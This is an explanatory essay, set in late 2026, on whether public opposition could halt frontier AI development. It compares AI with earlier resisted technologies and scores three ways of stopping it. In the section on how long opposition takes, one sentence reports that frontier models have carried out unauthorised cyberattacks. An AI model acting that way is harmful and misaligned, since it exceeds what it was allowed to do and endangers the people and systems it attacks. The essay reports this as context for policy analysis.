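Money didn't help the industry much. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), the campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 but lost nearly everywhere. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

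Some campaigners are now trying to turn this mood against AI itself. In the week of 30 November, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least a million dollars. Its model is the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, several million people signed that campaign's petitions, and its referendums passed in nine states. President Reagan first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later told the protesters "I'm with you".

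The United States never adopted the freeze, though the campaign may have helped bring about the arms treaties that followed. If Irreplaceable had the same success, it would likely slow AI development or make it safer, rather than stop it.

### "Yes, but" from the industry

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In September he called for the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, describes them:

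- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it themselves, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the most advanced models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones.
- The authorities could block a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without matching improvements in its safeguards.

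Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. But Amodei has called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep building, because it sold shares to the public for the first time in November.

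The White House opposes even a slowdown. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans have mostly followed him, while Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill. But AP notes that some Republicans have helped introduce proposals to slow AI down.

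Amodei also has critics in the industry and on the right. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out competitors.

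Elites are therefore at least as divided over AI as they were over the earlier technologies, but they mostly disagree about how fast to develop it and under what rules. Amodei's position resembles that of the Austrian People's Party in 1978, which said "yes, but" to nuclear power. That disagreement was enough to stop the Zwentendorf reactor because it led to a referendum in which people could only vote yes or no. Congress has many options between allowing AI and banning it, so a disagreement about speed is more likely to lead it to regulate the pace of development.

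### What people would have to give up

If companies stopped training new frontier models, people could keep using the existing ones. This makes a halt much easier for the public to accept than the closure of Sweden's reactors, which would have removed about a quarter of the country's electricity. But people would lose any improvements that newer models might have brought, and some of these could matter a great deal to them. Amodei hopes AI will lead to better treatments for major diseases, and Europeans who rejected GM food were much more willing to accept GM medicines.

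AI companies have no good substitute to sell. *Efficacy of AI Activism* compares AI with CFCs, ozone-damaging gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemical company DuPont supported an international agreement to cut CFCs once it saw that it could profit from replacements. If AI companies had to stop developing new models, they could keep selling their existing ones, but they would lose the chance to sell better ones and pull ahead of their competitors.

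Withdrawing existing systems would be harder on users. They could go back to search engines, older software and asking colleagues, but many would resent it. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Downloads of software that hides a user's location reportedly rose by 400%. Limits on particular uses usually disrupt less, because people can do the task as they did before. A company barred from screening job applicants with AI can pay someone to read the applications.

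### Users and investors

About 1.2 billion people now use ChatGPT every week. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than they spent the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Not all of this is for AI, but at that rate the four companies would spend in about four days what the government spent on the SST over eight years, which was nearly a billion dollars, or roughly $8 billion in today's money.

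A halt in training new AI models could face resistance from entrenched interests, even though nobody depends on those models yet. Concorde had no passengers in 1971, but the jobs and money invested in it helped keep the project going. Investors in AI are counting on better models. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, the November results worried investors who see data-centre construction as a pillar of the wider American economy. After a halt, companies would still need data centres to run existing models, but many of the centres would probably be worth less than their owners paid.

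Germany stopped an entrenched nuclear industry, but that industry had been shrinking for years by 2011. The AI industry is growing quickly, so it becomes harder to stop each year.

### China and a lead of less than a year

Trump argues that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Freedom Bunker, summarising Amodei's essay, reports that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

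Suppose American companies are nine months ahead. If they stop for a year and Chinese companies continue at the same speed, China will end up three months ahead. But if a shortage of advanced chips slows the Chinese companies to half speed, they will gain only six months, and the Americans will still be three months ahead. This is roughly why Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. He argues that a safer lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully. On these numbers, export controls could allow a one-year halt but not a two-year one.

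The example assumes that Chinese companies don't depend on American progress. They may depend on it to some extent, since a developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, which Amodei also wants to restrict. If so, an American halt would slow China down too. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues more generally that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a centre, the innovation usually doesn't just move abroad. But China already has companies less than a year behind, so it would not have to start from nothing.

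Congress ended the SST while Concorde and a Soviet rival were flying, so foreign competition doesn't always save a technology. But Americans risked losing only a market for airliners. A president who stopped AI development would have to persuade people that a Chinese lead wouldn't endanger the country's military or computer networks. The Sanders–Casar bill calls for international agreements to keep other countries from developing superintelligence. An agreement with China would remove most of the concern about a Chinese lead, if each side could check that the other was complying.

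### Models that nobody can recall

The six conditions leave out an important difference between AI and the earlier technologies. A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers called **weights**. If a company keeps the weights on its own computers, it can switch the model off. If it publishes them, as Meta and several Chinese companies have done with some of their models, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

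A ban on a published AI model would be harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear reactors or GM crops. Germany could verify that a reactor was closed. GM seed is easier to spread, but inspectors can visit fields. If a government closed the company that made a published model, existing copies would still work. The largest models need expensive hardware, so officials could probably find some of the people running them, but a small model can run on an ordinary computer.

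This makes the timing of a halt much more important. *Muddling Along* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop a technology from spreading once it exists. A halt in training would still prevent future models from spreading, but it couldn't stop the spread of those already published. Theft would have the same effect as publication, and Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the weights better.

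### How long opposition takes

AI may also change faster than people can organise against it. The table shows how long opponents of the earlier technologies took.

| Technology | Early organised protest | Binding decision | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American SST | Citizens League, 1967 | Congress refuses money, 1971 | 4 |
| Nuclear power in Austria | Marches against the Rüthi reactor, 1972 | Referendum, 1978 | 6 |
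| GM crops in the EU | Greenpeace's Liverpool campaign, 1996 | Approvals stop, 1998–1999 | 2–3 |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Protests along the Rhine, 1971 | Phase-out laws, 2002 and 2011 | 31 or 40 |
| AI | First protests against catastrophic risks, 2023 | None by early December 2026 | 3 so far |

The starting dates are debatable. Bo Lundberg, for example, began his campaign against supersonic airliners in 1960. But every halt took at least about two years, roughly seventeen times the six-week delay that Amodei calls "very substantial" in the race between AI companies. Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Two years ago, according to AP, people knew AI best for simple tasks such as looking up information and making images, whereas today's frontier models solve complex, multi-step problems and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

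Delay helped the SST's opponents, because the plane became heavier, louder and more expensive while they campaigned. It has helped AI's opponents in one way, since they can now cite the cyberattacks. But AI companies have also used the time to gain users and investors.

A binding decision can come quickly if opponents have prepared for it. Within days of the tsunami in Japan, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down, but only after decades of campaigning. Opponents of AI already have national organisations and a draft law, so they would not have to create them after a disaster.

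### What researchers expected in 2023

Charlie Harrison did two studies in 2023 on whether protests could stop AI. For one, he spent 70 to 80 hours on the European protests against GM crops and surveyed six historians. For the other, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, he spent only a few hours each on geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and GM crops. He looked for technologies that resembled AI in who was developing them and why people objected.

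Harrison estimated that protests raised the chance of Europe's halt to GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points. An increase of 40 points could mean that the halt had a 60% chance with the protests and a 20% chance without them. He estimated 10 to 30 points for Germany's nuclear phase-out, which seems reasonable for the marches after Fukushima but too low for the movement as a whole. These figures are guesses, and Harrison, who had joined AI protests, was open about their limits. He also chose cases in which protests might have worked, so his study can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

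Some of Harrison's judgements about AI are out of date. He wrote that "hundreds of millions, not billions" of people used AI models, but ChatGPT alone now has more users than that. He thought protesters' greatest weakness was a lack of political allies and doubted that any policymaker supported a pause, but several members of Congress now do. He also thought AI companies probably lobbied less than biotechnology companies had. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Musk alone spent more than three times that on the 2026 elections, though not all of it was about AI. But the November results supported Harrison's broader claim that activists can beat a rich industry, at least in local votes.

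For AI Impacts' project on "resisted technological temptations", its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials, but not GM crops, which are also on the project's list. One of the project's main lessons is that social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially if enforceable rules support them. *Muddling Along* adds that most such pauses have lasted about 50 years.

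AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at about $100 billion. Capital spending on AI in 2026 is far higher, which makes AI harder to stop than it was in 2023. But AI Impacts also expected the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful models needed large, easily tracked facilities, and powerful models have needed them so far.

AI Impacts' most serious doubt, which still stands, is whether partial success would be enough. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so preventing half the planned reactors achieves a good deal. But a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, opponents could be as successful as the anti-nuclear movement and still fail to prevent what they fear.

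### How a halt might happen, and why it might not

The most plausible way for opponents to halt AI starts with an approval procedure that many of its supporters would accept. Europe approved about nine GM crops before a minority of governments used the approval procedure to block new ones. If Congress gave an agency the power to block dangerous models, as Amodei proposes, opponents would have a formal decision to try to influence, which they now lack.

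Such an agency might also become stricter over time, as American nuclear regulators did. AI Impacts notes that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely credit them for approving something useful. Phil Aroneanu, a campaigner who runs Irreplaceable, expects politicians to abandon their support for unrestricted AI "dramatically" once some of them start. He has an interest in predicting this, but British supermarkets did drop GM ingredients in much the same way.

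A serious AI disaster could speed all this up or have the opposite effect. After a major cyberattack by a foreign AI system, many people would want better AI to defend against the next one, whereas nobody after Fukushima thought Germany needed more reactors to protect itself from the ones it had. Amodei already argues that AI may be the best defence against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. An accident inside an American company would probably help opponents of AI more.

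Until at least 2029, a president who opposes regulation would appoint the head of any new agency. By then, companies might have trained and published the models that opponents most want to prevent.

### AI's score on the six conditions

The table rates each way of stopping AI by the standards used for the earlier cases. "Yes" counts as one point and "Partly" as half.

| Condition | End training of more capable models | Limit particular uses | Withdraw systems in use |
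| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision point | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Salient opposition | Partly | Partly | No |
| Divided elites | Yes | Yes | No |
| Substitute | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Low entrenchment | No | Partly | No |
| Weak rivalry | No | Yes | No |
| Score out of 6 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |

By the same count, the four technologies that opposition stopped score between 5 and 5.5. In the four cases where opposition failed or only partly succeeded, the scores are 2 for American GM crops, 2.5 for Concorde, 3 for French nuclear power and 4 for Swedish nuclear power.

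Limits on uses of AI vary too much to share one rating. A ban on AI toys would not weaken a country in its rivalry with China, but a ban on military AI might weaken it a lot. The ratings for withdrawal are the least controversial, since hardly anyone in Congress or the industry wants to take AI away from people who already use it.

A halt in training scores the same as Concorde, but opponents of AI could raise that score. If Congress scheduled a vote, people voted on AI itself, and users were content with existing models, the three entries marked "Partly" would become "Yes". The score would then be 4, the same as for Sweden, where the reactors went ahead. An agreement with China could raise it to 5, level with the SST and German nuclear power.

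These totals give all six conditions equal weight, though there is no good reason to think they matter equally. The earlier cases provide especially little evidence that weak rivalry matters. If that condition is left out, the four technologies that opposition stopped score between 4 and 5 out of 5, and a halt in AI training could reach 4 without any agreement with China.
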